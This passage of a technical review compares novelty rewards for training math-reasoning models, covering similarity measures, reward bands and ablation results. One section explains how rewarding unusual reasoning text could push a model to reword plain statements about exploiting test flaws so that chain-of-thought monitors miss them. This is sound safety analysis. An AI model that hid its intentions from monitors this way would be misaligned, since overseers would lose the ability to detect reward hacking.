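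For A, the list might be "multiply the number of people by the number of partners" and "halve the result to remove double counting". B's list should be nearly the same, because the summary removes most of the differences in phrasing. C's list might be "count the new handshakes at each arrival" and "add them up". If matching steps have a distance of 0.1 and all other pairs of steps have a distance of 0.5, then A is 0.1 from B and 0.5 from C.

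In this form, RPD depends on which solution comes first. Suppose a solution D carries out A's two steps and then checks the answer with C's two. Measured from A, the distance is 0 because both of A's steps have an exact match in D. Measured from D, the distance is 0.25 because two of D's steps match exactly and the other two are each 0.5 away from the closest step in A. If training measures the distance from the new completion, D would therefore receive a bonus for adding a check. RPD also ignores the order of the steps.

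The summary is the most useful part of RPD but also the most prone to error. If the summarising model describes the same step differently in two solutions, or describes two different steps in the same general terms, the embeddings will reflect the error. RPD also requires running another language model on every completion.

### Improbability under a reference model

Maniparambil and colleagues use the frozen model to score each completion separately, by the average of its 100 largest token surprisals, rather than comparing completions directly. Completions with nothing in common can therefore get the same score, just as identical ones do.

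The frozen model may assign low probability to tokens in a completion because the method is unusual, or only because the wording is. In solution B, "apiece" is probably less likely than "each" would be, although it means the same.

The score also tends to rise with length. Suppose 1% of tokens have a surprisal of 4 and the rest have a surprisal of 0. A completion of 5,000 tokens then contains 50 surprising tokens, so its top 100 surprisals average 2. A completion of 10,000 tokens contains 100, so its top 100 average 4. Maniparambil and colleagues compare scores only among correct completions for the same prompt, so this effect matters less when those completions are of similar length.

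### A judge's verdict

The most direct way to find out whether two solutions share a method is to ask a language model. Lee and colleagues give OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a problem and its correct solutions and ask it to sort the solutions into groups by approach. Their definition says that two approaches differ if they differ meaningfully in at least one of three respects:

- **the mathematical tools**, such as algebra or geometry;
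- **how the solution sets up the problem**, such as defining an auxiliary function or substituting directly;
- **the viewpoint**, such as coordinate geometry or classical geometry without coordinates.

Simpler instructions produced too many groups, because the judge separated solutions that differed only in notation or by an extra check. The final instructions list such differences as irrelevant and tell the judge to merge groups when in doubt. Two solutions should usually go in the same group if the same one-sentence explanation of why the method works fits both. "Count every handshake from both ends and halve" fits A and B but not C, so the judge should put C in its own group.

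Long lists of solutions need two passes. The judge first sorts the solutions into groups, in batches of up to eight, and then sorts one representative from each group. Every solution goes into the same final group as its representative. If the first pass wrongly puts two methods in one group, the second can't separate them.

Approach coverage uses the groups to score the whole model. Cov@16 is the expected number of groups among 16 correct completions for a problem, averaged over problems. It depends on both how many methods the model uses and how often it uses each one. A model that splits its correct solutions evenly between two methods has a Cov@16 of almost 2. If it uses one method for 95% of its correct solutions, the other appears in only 56% of samples of 16, so Cov@16 is 1.56.

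A verdict of "same" or "different" doesn't show how similar two solutions are, and it can change with the prompt or the order of the solutions. Zhou and colleagues had a judge compare each pair of solutions twice, once in each order, and kept only the pairs on which the two verdicts agreed. Lee and colleagues' judge cost about $7 to sort up to 64 solutions for each of 150 problems. That is cheap for evaluating a finished model, but a training run can produce hundreds of thousands of completions.

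### From many similarities to one score

Most of these measures compare two completions at a time, but the reference set for a new completion usually contains several. The trainer has to combine the similarities into one score, and the rule for combining them can change which of two new completions ranks as more novel.

Suppose two new completions are each compared with the same four earlier ones. The first has similarities of 0.95, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.60 to them, and the second has a similarity of 0.70 to each.

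| Rule | First completion | Second completion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − average similarity | 0.3125 | 0.30 |
| 1 − highest similarity | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 1 − equal mix of the two | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The first completion is almost a copy of an earlier one. The maximum similarity, which *ExTra* uses, shows this, but the average obscures it, as it does with a large archive. *LLM Generation Novelty Through the Lens of Semantic Similarity* (Davydov, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) applies the same rule to training data. It defines the novelty of a model's output as the distance to the closest training document, since one close match shows that the content isn't new.

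The maximum has the opposite weakness, because it ignores how many close matches a completion has. Suppose six of eight completions use algebra and two use geometry, and a perfect similarity measure gives 1 for the same method and 0 for different methods. Every completion has at least one match, so the maximum gives all eight a novelty of 0. It therefore stops favouring the rarer method once that method has appeared twice. The average still favours it, giving each geometry solution a novelty of 1 − 1/7, or 0.86, and each algebra solution 1 − 5/7, or 0.29.

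Zhou and colleagues combine the two for this reason:

novelty = 1 − (α × average similarity + (1 − α) × highest similarity)

with α = 0.5. In the group of eight, this gives 0.14 to each algebra solution and 0.43 to each geometric one, so it preserves the preference for the rarer method while still penalising close copies. Their average covers only the siblings that the majority vote puts on the same side as the completion, whereas their maximum covers every sibling.

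### A score for the whole set

Another option is to score the variety of a whole group at once. DQO, the other training method that Lee and colleagues examine, arranges the similarities of all pairs in a matrix M and uses the logarithm of its determinant. For two completions with similarity s, M has 1s on the diagonal and s in the other two places, so the determinant is

det M = 1 − s²

The quantity 1 − s², where s is the cosine similarity of two embeddings, is 0.64 when s is 0.60, about 0.10 when s is 0.95, and 0 for exact copies. It is the square of the area of the parallelogram formed by the two embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. With more completions, the area becomes a volume, which is large when the embeddings point in many different directions and zero when one of them is a linear combination of the others.

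The determinant can distinguish between sets that have the same average similarity. Suppose four completions consist of two pairs of exact copies, with a similarity of 0 between the pairs. The average similarity over all six possible pairs is 1/3, and the determinant is 0. If all four completions instead had a similarity of 1/3 to each other, the average would be the same, but the determinant would be about 0.59.

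Because one exact copy makes the determinant 0, and the logarithm of 0 is undefined, DQO adds a small number to every entry on the diagonal. *ExTra* uses a gentler version, log det(I + αK), to evaluate its trained models. K is the similarity matrix, I has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere, and α is a positive constant. With the perfect measure and α = 1, the determinant is the product of (1 + group size) over all methods:

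| Methods among four completions | Determinant | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| One method four times | 5 | 1.61 |
| Three of one, one of another | 4 × 2 = 8 | 2.08 |
| Two of each | 3 × 3 = 9 | 2.20 |
| Four different methods | 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 | 2.77 |

The score rises with the number of methods and with how evenly the completions are spread across them. With real embeddings, the score is only as accurate as the similarities in the matrix. If two solutions that differ only in wording have dissimilar embeddings, the determinant will increase as though they used different methods.

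### Shared text and length

Correct solutions to one problem restate the conditions, define the same variables and present the answer in the same format, whatever their method. Lee and colleagues call this shared scaffolding. To estimate it, they find the share of correct solutions that contain each word, then average these shares over all the words in a solution. The median across their problems was 61.2%. This overstates the scaffolding somewhat, because "the" and "is" occur in nearly every solution, but it shows that little of the text may be specific to the method.

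Shared scaffolding limits the measured distance between solutions that use different methods. If two solutions have 100 bigrams each and share 60 from the scaffolding, their distance can't exceed 1 − 60/140, or about 0.57, even if everything else differs. This limit doesn't apply to a solution that keeps the same method but rewords the scaffolding as well.

Length distorts the scores too. Suppose one solution has 50 different bigrams, and another copies it in full and adds 150 new ones. They share 50 of 200 bigrams, so their distance is 0.75 despite the copying. The extra text could be a second method or padding.

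Davydov and colleagues point out that verbatim overlap drops to zero as the compared passages get longer, which makes a paraphrase look new. Embedding scores also shift with length, so the same score can mean different things for short and long texts. To correct for length, they divide each score by the median score of human-written text cut into pieces of the same size.

A novelty reward may need a similar correction, because the length of completions can change a lot during training. In one run by Zhou and colleagues, the average length grew from 593 tokens at step 40 to 1,983 at step 105. If average similarity changed between those two steps, the change could be partly due to length.

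### The input limit of embedding models

An embedding model accepts only a limited amount of text. *ExTra* uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model whose card, Hugging Face's *all MiniLM L6 v2*, describes it as a "sentence and short paragraph encoder". By default, the model discards everything after the first 256 word pieces, which are units of text similar to tokens. A user, luciancap001, noted on the model's discussion page, in *Model Card describes input size as 256 but Tokenizer is using 512*, that one of the model's settings had changed to 512 while the card still gave 256.

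Both limits are far below the length of a long completion. *ExTra* allows up to 4,096 tokens per completion during training and doesn't mention splitting completions before computing their embeddings. If its code uses the embedding model's defaults, the embedding of a 4,096-token completion reflects roughly the first sixteenth of the text, or the first eighth with the higher limit.

The opening of a solution often restates the problem, so it probably contains a lot of scaffolding. Two completions that begin identically and then use different methods would have a similarity of 1, and the trainer would treat them as copies. A model could also earn the bonus by varying its first paragraph while solving every problem the same way. These problems would be smaller if the model usually announces its method at the start, or if most completions are much shorter than the maximum.

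The same limit affects the log-determinant score in *ExTra*'s evaluation, which uses embeddings from the same MiniLM-L6 family of models as the reward. Completions in the evaluation could run to 31,744 tokens, so with a limit of 256, the embedding would cover less than 1% of the longest ones. Averaged over six benchmarks, the score was 4.98 for the model trained with the full method and 4.29 for the one trained with GRPO. The paper takes this as a sign that the completions cover a broader range of meaning. The full method may well produce more varied openings, but the score is weak evidence about the reasoning that follows.

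One remedy is an embedding model with a larger limit. Lee and colleagues include long-input models in their comparisons but note that few are designed for mathematics. Another remedy is to split the text. Davydov and colleagues cut training documents into pieces of 512 tokens, with an overlap of 50 so that a passage at a boundary isn't lost. At those settings, a 4,096-token completion becomes nine pieces, and two such completions require 81 comparisons instead of one. The trainer then has to combine the 81 similarities, for example by matching each piece with the most similar piece of the other completion, as RPD does with steps.

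## How is novelty combined with the reward for a correct answer?

The simplest way to use a novelty score is to add it to the reward of every completion, right or wrong. But a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones, so the easiest way for a model to get a high novelty score is to make unusual mistakes.

On a hard problem, all six completions in a group may be wrong. Each then gets a verifiable reward of 0, and without a novelty bonus the model learns nothing from them. Suppose five make the same mistake and get a bonus of 0.2 each, while the sixth uses an irrelevant theorem and gets 0.8. GRPO then gives the sixth an advantage of +2.24 and each of the others −0.45. The group would get the same advantages without a bonus if the sixth completion were correct and the others wrong.

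In a group with some correct completions, the weight on novelty determines whether a wrong completion can earn more than a correct one. If novelty can't exceed 1 and its weight is 0.5, a wrong completion earns at most 0.5, which is less than any correct one earns. With a weight of 2, a wrong completion with a novelty of 0.9 earns 1.8, while a correct one with a novelty of 0.1 earns 1.2.

Some reward for novel wrong answers may still be worthwhile. If the model has never solved a problem, it has to try something new to get its first success, and a bonus given only to correct answers can't encourage that.

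### A bonus for correct completions only

*ExTra* uses a correctness gate, which sets the bonus to zero for every wrong completion:

novelty = 1 − highest cosine similarity, if the answer is correct; otherwise 0

final advantage = GRPO advantage + γ × novelty

The highest similarity is the similarity to the closest correct sibling or stored completion. The weight γ is 1 in the main experiments. In the earlier group of six, the three algebra solutions have a novelty of 0.1, the geometric one has 0.9, and two completions are wrong. The final advantages are +0.81 for each algebra solution, +1.61 for the geometric one and −1.41 for each wrong completion. Only correct completions can gain from novelty, so it can't give a wrong completion a higher advantage than a correct one.

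A fixed bonus matters more on easy problems, because the GRPO advantage of a correct completion shrinks as more of its siblings are correct.

| Correct completions out of six | GRPO advantage of each correct one | A bonus of 0.4 adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.24 | 18% |
| 3 | +1.00 | 40% |
| 5 | +0.45 | 89% |
| 6 | 0 | The whole advantage |

Correctness dominates the update when the model rarely solves a problem. When the model always solves it, GRPO with only the correctness reward would give no learning signal, so the novelty bonus provides one.

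If all six completions are wrong, the gate leaves every advantage at zero. *ExTra* handles this case by reusing the failed completions rather than rewarding their novelty. The trainer cuts them into partial solutions and picks one where the model was, on average, least uncertain about its next token. In a later batch, the model continues from that point. The idea is that coherent reasoning tends to go with low uncertainty, but the link is modest. Over 600 partial solutions to 22 problems, the rank correlation between this uncertainty and the success rate of the continuations was −0.23.

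### Adding the bonus before or after normalisation

GRPO normalises the rewards in a group by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A trainer can add the novelty bonus to the rewards before this step or to the advantages after it. The order matters most when every completion is correct.

Take six correct completions. Five repeat a familiar solution and get a bonus of 0.05 each, and the sixth gets 0.40.

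| | Each of the five repeats | The novel completion |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Advantage if added afterwards, with a weight of 1 | +0.05 | +0.40 |
| Advantage if added before, with any positive weight | −0.45 | +2.24 |

If the trainer adds the novelty bonus after computing the advantages, every advantage is positive, and a repeat just gets a smaller one. If it adds the bonus before computing them, repeats get negative advantages, as wrong completions usually do, even when their answers are correct.

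Lowering the novelty weight doesn't reduce the penalty for repeats. With a weight of 1, the rewards are 1.05 and 1.40, with a mean of 1.108 and a standard deviation of 0.130. Each repeat therefore gets (1.05 − 1.108) / 0.130, or −0.45. A weight of 0.1 makes both the distance from the mean and the standard deviation ten times smaller, so each repeat still gets −0.45.

The size of the bonuses cancels too. Whenever five completions tie and the sixth scores higher, the advantages are −0.45 for each of the five and +2.24 for the sixth, even if the bonuses are 0.050 and 0.051. A difference that small could come from a change of wording, but it updates the model as strongly as a new method would.

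Subtracting the mean makes the repeats' advantages negative, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the weight. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DRA-GRPO*, also train with a variant called Dr. GRPO, which leaves out the division. Repeats are still penalised under this variant, but the weight controls the size of the penalty. With a weight of 0.1, the repeats in this example would get about −0.006 and the novel completion +0.029.

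When some completions are wrong, the weight on novelty matters even with division by the standard deviation. In the group with three algebra solutions, one geometric one and two failures, a weight of 2 cuts each algebra solution's advantage from +0.71 to +0.14, and a weight above about 3.3 makes it negative. The wide spread in novelty increases the standard deviation, which weakens the signal from correctness. *ExTra* gives this as a reason for adding the bonus after the division, but its experiments don't compare the two orders.

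The difference between earning less and being penalised is less sharp than the signs suggest. Because probabilities must sum to 1, a method can become less likely even when its advantage is positive. Shen and colleagues show that a reward term adds nothing to the expected update if it doesn't depend on what the model sampled. For example, giving every possible completion the same reward of 0.05 would have no effect on average.

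Suppose the model always solves the problem, using algebra five times in six and geometry otherwise, with the bonuses above. The average bonus is 0.108. Algebra's bonus is 0.058 below this average and geometry's is 0.292 above it, so probability moves from algebra to geometry on average, whether the bonus is added before or after normalisation. Adding it before makes these differences 7.7 times larger, because normalisation then divides them by the standard deviation of the bonuses, 0.130.

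When a model sometimes fails, a bonus added after normalisation slightly favours correctness as well as novelty, because even a familiar correct solution earns 0.05 and a wrong one earns nothing. This effect is lost in an all-correct group if the trainer adds the bonus before normalisation, because the part that all the completions share cancels.

Strong pressure against repetition might help a model that has already settled on one method. But it also takes probability away from correct solutions, and some of that probability may go to incorrect ones.

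### Separate reward bands

EVOL-RL, the method of Zhou and colleagues, relies on a majority vote instead of an answer key, so it can't use a correctness gate. All 64 completions that the model writes for a problem count in the vote, and a random 32 of them go into the update. Each completion's reward depends on which side of the vote it is on:

- **Majority answer:** 0.5 + 0.5 × u, which lies between 0.5 and 1
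- **Any other answer:** −1 + 0.5 × u, which lies between −1 and −0.5
- **No number in the answer box:** −1

Here u is the completion's novelty, rescaled separately for completions with the majority answer and for the rest, so that the least novel in each group gets 0 and the most novel gets 1. Even the least novel completion with the majority answer gets a reward at least 1 point higher than the most novel completion with another answer.

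In a group of six with two dissenting answers, the rewards could look like this:

| Completion | Novelty | u | Reward | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra, majority answer | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.46 |
| Algebra, majority answer | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.53 | +0.50 |
| Algebra, majority answer | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.56 | +0.54 |
| Geometry, majority answer | 0.45 | 1 | 1.00 | +1.18 |
| Other answer, more familiar | 0.20 | 0 | −1.00 | −1.70 |
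| Other answer, less familiar | 0.50 | 1 | −0.50 | −0.98 |

EVOL-RL deliberately gives a smaller penalty to completions that disagree with the majority answer if they are novel, because the majority may be wrong. If it is, any correct completion is in the minority, and a smaller penalty makes training suppress it more slowly. The advantage is usually still negative, though, and the novelty score can't distinguish a correct minority answer from an unusual wrong one.

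Zhou and colleagues also meant their equal mix of average and highest similarity to penalize rare slips less than common mistakes. Suppose two dissenting completions each follow the majority's reasoning closely, with a highest similarity of 0.95, but go wrong near the end. One makes a rare slip and has an average similarity of 0.40 to the other dissenters, which gives it a novelty score of about 0.33. The other makes a common mistake and has an average similarity of 0.90, which gives it a score of about 0.08 and a larger penalty.

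The rescaling works against this aim when only one completion disagrees with the majority answer. That completion is both the least and the most novel in the minority, so the formula sets u to 0. The completion then gets a reward of −1, the same as one with no answer. This happens when the vote is nearly unanimous and alternatives are scarcest.

Because the bands determine the reward before GRPO normalises it, EVOL-RL can penalise repetition of the majority answer. If all six completions agree, and five have a novelty score of 0.05 while one has 0.40, the five get a reward of 0.5 and the other gets 1. Their advantages are again −0.45 and +2.24. This can also happen when the vote isn't unanimous. Suppose 30 of 32 completions agree, with an average u of 0.3, and the other two have an average u of 0.5. The mean reward is then about 0.56, so the least novel majority completions, which get a reward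 of 0.5, have negative advantages.

The bands can be wider or narrower. When both are 1.5 wide, the top of the lower band touches the bottom of the upper one, and accuracy fell sharply at that width in Zhou and colleagues' tests. They also ran a version that checks answers against an answer key instead of using the vote.

EVOL-RL also relaxes GRPO's limit on how far one round of updates can raise a token's probability. Zhou and colleagues set the upper limit at 1.28 times the old probability, further from 1 than the lower limit. A token at 50% can then rise to 64%, but a token at 1% can rise only to 1.28%. A tight limit therefore slows the growth of rare solutions most, however large their advantages are.

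### Dividing the reward by redundancy

DRA-GRPO multiplies instead of adding. It divides a completion's reward by 1 plus the sum of its cosine similarities to all its siblings:

adjusted reward = reward / (1 + sum of similarities to siblings)

The adjusted reward replaces the original one before GRPO normalises the group. Suppose five correct algebra solutions have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.60 to a correct geometric one. Each algebra solution's similarities to the others sum to 4 × 0.95 + 0.60 = 4.40, so its reward falls from 1 to 1/(1 + 4.40), or 0.185. The geometric solution's similarities sum to 5 × 0.60 = 3, so its reward falls to 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. After normalisation, the advantages are again −0.45 for each algebra solution and +2.24 for the geometric one.

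If wrong completions earn 0, the division leaves them at 0, so it works like a correctness gate. If they earned partial credit for good formatting, an unusual wrong completion would keep more of that credit than a common one. If they earned −1, a common mistake with a sum of 4.40 would end up at −0.185, and an unusual one with a sum of 3 at −0.25. The formula would then penalise the unusual mistake more, which is the opposite of what EVOL-RL does.

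DRA-GRPO's sum includes incorrect completions from the same group, whereas *ExTra* compares a correct completion only with other correct ones. Suppose a group has one correct algebra solution, one correct geometric solution and four failed attempts at algebra. The two methods are equally common among the correct solutions, but DRA-GRPO still gives the algebra solution a smaller reward because it resembles the failures. This could help move the model away from an approach that usually fails, but it doesn't measure variety among correct solutions.

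The division also shrinks the gap between right and wrong answers. In the example above, even the geometric solution keeps only a quarter of its reward. GRPO restores the scale when it divides by the standard deviation, but Dr. GRPO doesn't do this, so its learning signal becomes several times weaker.

To motivate the method, Chen, Zhu and colleagues checked whether completions with more dissimilar embeddings also differed more in reward. For over 80% of prompts, they found no statistically significant correlation. This doesn't rule out a relationship, but a strong one would be surprising because the reward mostly reflects the final answer.

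The three designs differ as follows:

| Design | How novelty enters | Effect on a novel wrong completion | Effect on repeats when all six are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ExTra* | Added to the advantage after normalisation | None | Small positive advantage |
| EVOL-RL | Sets the place within a band before normalisation | Usually a smaller penalty | Negative advantage |
| DRA-GRPO | Divides the reward before normalisation | None, if wrong answers earn 0 | Negative advantage |

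### What the coverage theorem guarantees

The theorem behind EVOL-RL is the earlier result that a small enough weight on dissimilarity leaves the best achievable model fully correct and makes it use every correct method. It concerns a simpler objective than the reward bands:

objective = expected correctness + λ × expected dissimilarity of two sampled completions

Zhou and colleagues assume that the trainer knows which completions are correct. They also assume that the dissimilarity of two completions is the same in both directions, which rules out the one-directional form of Reasoning Path Divergence, and that it has a maximum, Dmax, over all pairs. Finally, they assume that the correct completions use at least two methods, and that two different completions always have dissimilarity D_in if they use the same method and a larger dissimilarity, D_out, if they use different methods.

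Under these assumptions, the result holds for any λ strictly between 0 and 1/(2·Dmax). If the methods are also symmetric, the optimum spreads probability evenly over all correct completions.

The limit on λ keeps the dissimilarity term from outweighing correctness. If a tiny amount of probability, ε, moves from a wrong completion to a correct one, expected correctness rises by ε. The dissimilarity term compares two samples, and the move affects both, so that term can fall by at most about 2·λ·Dmax·ε. The move therefore raises the expected combined reward whenever 2·λ·Dmax is less than 1. If Dmax is 1, λ has to stay below 0.5.

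Coverage comes from the dissimilarity term. If methods have shares w₁, w₂ and so on, two sampled completions use the same method with probability w₁² + w₂² + …. Each method has many possible wordings, so we can ignore the small chance of sampling the same text twice. The expected dissimilarity is then

D_out − (D_out − D_in) × (w₁² + w₂² + …)

If D_out is larger than D_in, the term grows as the shares become more even. The table shows this for two methods with D_in = 0.1 and D_out = 0.5. Its last column uses two bigram distances from the handshake example, 0.87 between solutions with the same method and 0.65 between solutions with different methods.

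| Shares of algebra and geometry | Sum of squared shares | Dissimilarity, methods further apart | Dissimilarity, wordings further apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.905 | 0.14 | 0.85 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.76 |

The ranking reverses in the last column. The model would score highest by dropping geometry and writing the algebra solution in as many ways as possible. The guarantee of correctness would still hold, because it depends only on Dmax, but the guarantee of coverage would not.

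A measure that treats a change of method as a bigger difference than a change of wording still rewards rewording to some extent. In the third column, a model that always writes the same algebra solution has a dissimilarity of 0. Varying only the wording raises this to 0.10, a third of the value for an even split between the methods. Rewording is no longer the best strategy, but it may be easier to learn than a second method.

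The theorem doesn't cover EVOL-RL's actual reward, which uses a majority vote, rescaled novelty and GRPO's normalisation. When every completion in a group is correct and the bonus is added before normalisation, the bonus's weight cancels out, so the theorem's condition on λ has no equivalent in that case.

### Scoring the chain of thought

All three designs compute novelty from text that includes the model's reasoning. Any program whose score for this text affects the reward is an automated grader of the reasoning, even if it only compares embeddings.

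Developers have a safety reason to hide the chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer, from graders. Training may discourage a model from showing an intention to misbehave in its output, but *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that the reasoning may still show it. A monitor, such as a second model that reads the reasoning, can then flag it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that states in its reasoning that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. If the reward also depends on the reasoning, training can change what the model writes there, and the reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what the model is doing.

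On 28 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade monitoring. Read literally, this guideline would rule out a novelty term computed from the reasoning text.

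A novelty term gives a smaller bonus to phrases that are already common in the reference set. If a model often states plainly that it will exploit a flaw in a test, a more unusual wording could earn a higher bonus and be harder for a monitor to recognise, even though the novelty term doesn't directly reward hiding anything. A correctness gate wouldn't prevent this, because a completion that passes the test by exploiting the flaw counts as correct.

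The evidence on graded reasoning is fairly reassuring, but it concerns other kinds of grader. OpenAI accidentally gave graders access to the chain of thought in some training runs for recent models. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's evidence that this did not damage monitorability and mostly agrees with its analysis. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* also found that reinforcement learning at the scale of its frontier models did not appear to make their reasoning meaningfully harder to monitor. Neither result isolates the effect of rewarding unusual reasoning. *ExTra* and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether their bonuses affect monitoring, so the concern about novelty terms rests on the general argument.

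The trainer could instead score only what comes after the reasoning. Counting final answers does this, but it can't distinguish two methods that reach the same answer. If the model writes a separate solution for the user, the trainer could compare those solutions. The grader then wouldn't read the chain of thought, but the model could learn to vary its explanations while reasoning the same way each time. Because the same parameters produce both texts, rewarding varied solutions could still have some effect on the reasoning.

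Another option is to use signals from inside a model. *ExTra* tested a bonus based on how improbable a completion is under the model being trained. This needs no separate program to read the text, but it still puts pressure on wording because the score depends on every word. The fingerprints in MEDS depend less directly on wording because they record how the network's layers score the first token of the final answer. Rewarding unusual fingerprints would instead put pressure on the model's internal computation, which could be a problem for any monitor that relies on reading it.

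## Do novelty rewards improve results?

Three studies each trained the same model with and without a novelty reward and compared the two versions on mathematics problems. The version with the reward did better each time, usually by more on pass@16 or pass@32 than on pass@1. But the size of the gain depends on the weight of the reward and the rest of the training method. The evidence also comes from few training runs and small test sets.

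| Model | Training problems | Pass@1, without → with | Pass@16, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Competition mathematics | 47.1 → 51.1 | 66.4 → 70.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, also continuing from partial solutions | Competition mathematics | 48.0 → 52.0 | 65.2 → 73.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | MATH-500, without answers | 37.6 → 40.8 | 61.0 → 70.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | AIME24, without answers | 39.9 → 41.0 | 66.5 → 69.0 |
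| OLMo3-7B | Logic puzzles | 2.8 → 3.2 | 29.0 → 36.0 (pass@32) |

The two Qwen3-1.7B rows come from *ExTra* and average six mathematics benchmarks. The Qwen3-4B rows come from Zhou and colleagues and average five benchmarks, four in mathematics and one in science. The last row comes from Maniparambil and colleagues, who tested on OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 very hard problems.

### What novelty adds to the rest of the method

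The full *ExTra* method averaged 52.0% on pass@1 and 73.2% on pass@16, compared with 47.1% and 66.4% for plain GRPO. Some of this gain comes from a component other than the novelty reward, which lets the model continue from partial solutions to problems it has failed. Used alone, the novelty reward raised pass@1 by 4.0 points and pass@16 by 4.2, while the other component raised pass@1 by 0.9 points and lowered pass@16 by 1.2.

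The novelty reward helped more when it was added to a version that already used partial solutions, raising pass@16 by 8.0 points. The paper attributes this to novelty giving the model a more varied pool of partial solutions to continue from. That is plausible, but the evidence is a difference of 3.8 points, and the paper reports no repeat runs.

The gains were smaller on Nemotron-1.5B, a stronger starting point. The full method raised average pass@1 from 57.9% to 58.9% and pass@16 from 77.2% to 79.8%. The paper gives no result for novelty alone on this model.

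Zhou and colleagues removed the parts of EVOL-RL in turn: novelty, the entropy bonus and the looser limit on rising token probabilities. This table shows pass@16, averaged over the five benchmarks:

| Added to the majority vote | Trained on MATH-500 | Trained on AIME24 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (TTRL) | 57.8 | 51.8 |
| Novelty only | 67.0 | 60.3 |
| Entropy bonus and looser limit | 61.0 | 66.5 |
| Novelty and looser limit | 66.4 | 61.9 |
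| Novelty and entropy bonus | 62.1 | 60.4 |
| All three | 70.0 | 69.0 |

When the model trained on MATH-500, novelty mattered most of the three parts. Removing it lowered the average by 9.0 points, and pass@16 on AIME24 fell from 43.2% to 27.0%. When the model trained on the 30 problems of AIME24, removing novelty led to a drop of only 2.5 points, while removing either of the other parts led to a drop of more than 7.

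Adding novelty to the bare majority vote still gained 8.5 points on AIME24. The three parts seem to be partial substitutes, so how much novelty helps depends on which of the others are already in use. A developer who already uses an entropy bonus and a looser limit might gain much less from novelty than the comparison with TTRL suggests.

Some of the results are hard to explain. On MATH-500, novelty alone beat novelty plus an entropy bonus by almost 5 points. On AIME24, removing only the entropy bonus left average pass@1 at 31.2%, about the same as before training, but also removing the looser limit brought it back up to 36.8%. The parts may interact, or some runs may have gone badly.

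Maniparambil and colleagues first trained OLMo3-7B to imitate worked puzzle solutions, then ran reinforcement learning with and without the frozen-reference bonus, keeping everything else the same. They used GSPO, a relative of GRPO that proved more stable with their long completions. Before reinforcement learning, pass@32 on OlymMATH-Hard was 23%. It rose to 29% without the bonus and 36% with it.

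An entropy bonus may work as well as a novelty bonus, at least for a while. In a smaller pilot with two puzzles and shorter completions, both peaked at a pass@32 of 28%. The entropy run peaked at step 5 and then declined, while the novelty run was stable through step 20. Only the novelty bonus was tested in a full-scale run, so the two have not been compared at that scale.

### The weight and the measure of similarity

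A novelty reward can easily be too strong. *ExTra* varied the weight γ while keeping everything else the same:

| Weight | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

At a weight of 5, both scores are lower than with plain GRPO, even though the correctness gate still kept wrong completions from receiving a bonus. The gate alone therefore isn't enough to protect accuracy. When five out of six completions are correct, a novelty of 0.4 would add 2.0 to a GRPO advantage of only 0.45. The update would then depend mostly on which correct completion was the most unusual.

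The width of the reward bands plays the same role in EVOL-RL, and the results were similar. As the bands widened from 0.5 to 1, 1.5 and 2, pass@16 on AIME24 fell from 43.2% to 35.7%, 24.0% and 16.4%. Pass@1 on MATH-500 fell from 79.8% to 36.4%, far below the 67.4% the model scored before training. Even at a width of 1, where completions with the majority answer still earn at least as much as those without it, most scores were lower than at 0.5.

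Neither sweep locates the best weight precisely, and both use the same benchmarks as the main results. If the researchers chose the weight from these scores, the reported gains are probably somewhat too high.

The frozen-reference bonus also lowered average accuracy on the puzzles the model trained on. The average over the four types of puzzle was 63.8% with ordinary training and 56.8% with the bonus, measured at the checkpoint that did best in mathematics. Accuracy fell from 79.5% to 46.0% on Bridges, one of the four types, but rose on two others.

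*ExTra* also compared three measures of novelty, each combined with continuing from partial solutions:

| Measure of novelty | Pass@1 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| No novelty bonus | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| Improbability under the model being trained | 49.4 | 67.9 |
| New four-word sequences | 51.0 | 68.2 |
| Embedding dissimilarity | 52.0 | 73.2 |

Embeddings did best, by 5 points on pass@16. But counting four-word sequences, which measures only wording, produced three quarters of the gain in pass@1. The paper interprets the pass@16 difference as a sign that embeddings capture different lines of reasoning. The difference could also come from how the novelty reward was weighted. The same weight can have a stronger or weaker effect depending on how widely a measure's scores vary, and the paper doesn't report tuning the weight for each measure.

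*ExTra* also lacks a useful control. Its bonus favours correctness as well as novelty, so a run that gave correct completions a constant or random bonus of the same average size would show how much of the gain comes from the extra reward for being correct.

None of the three studies shows whether storing past completions helps, because none compares the same model trained with and without a memory. Zhou and colleagues got a large gain without a memory, comparing each completion only with its siblings. Song and colleagues come closest to a direct test, but they count final answers, so their results don't show whether a memory of earlier reasoning would help.

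### How much could be chance?

AIME24 and AIME25 have only 30 problems each, so the pass@16 gains of 20 and 10 points that *ExTra* reports on them amount to six and three problems. Because each benchmark counts equally in the average, those nine problems account for 5.0 points of the full method's 6.8-point average lead over GRPO.

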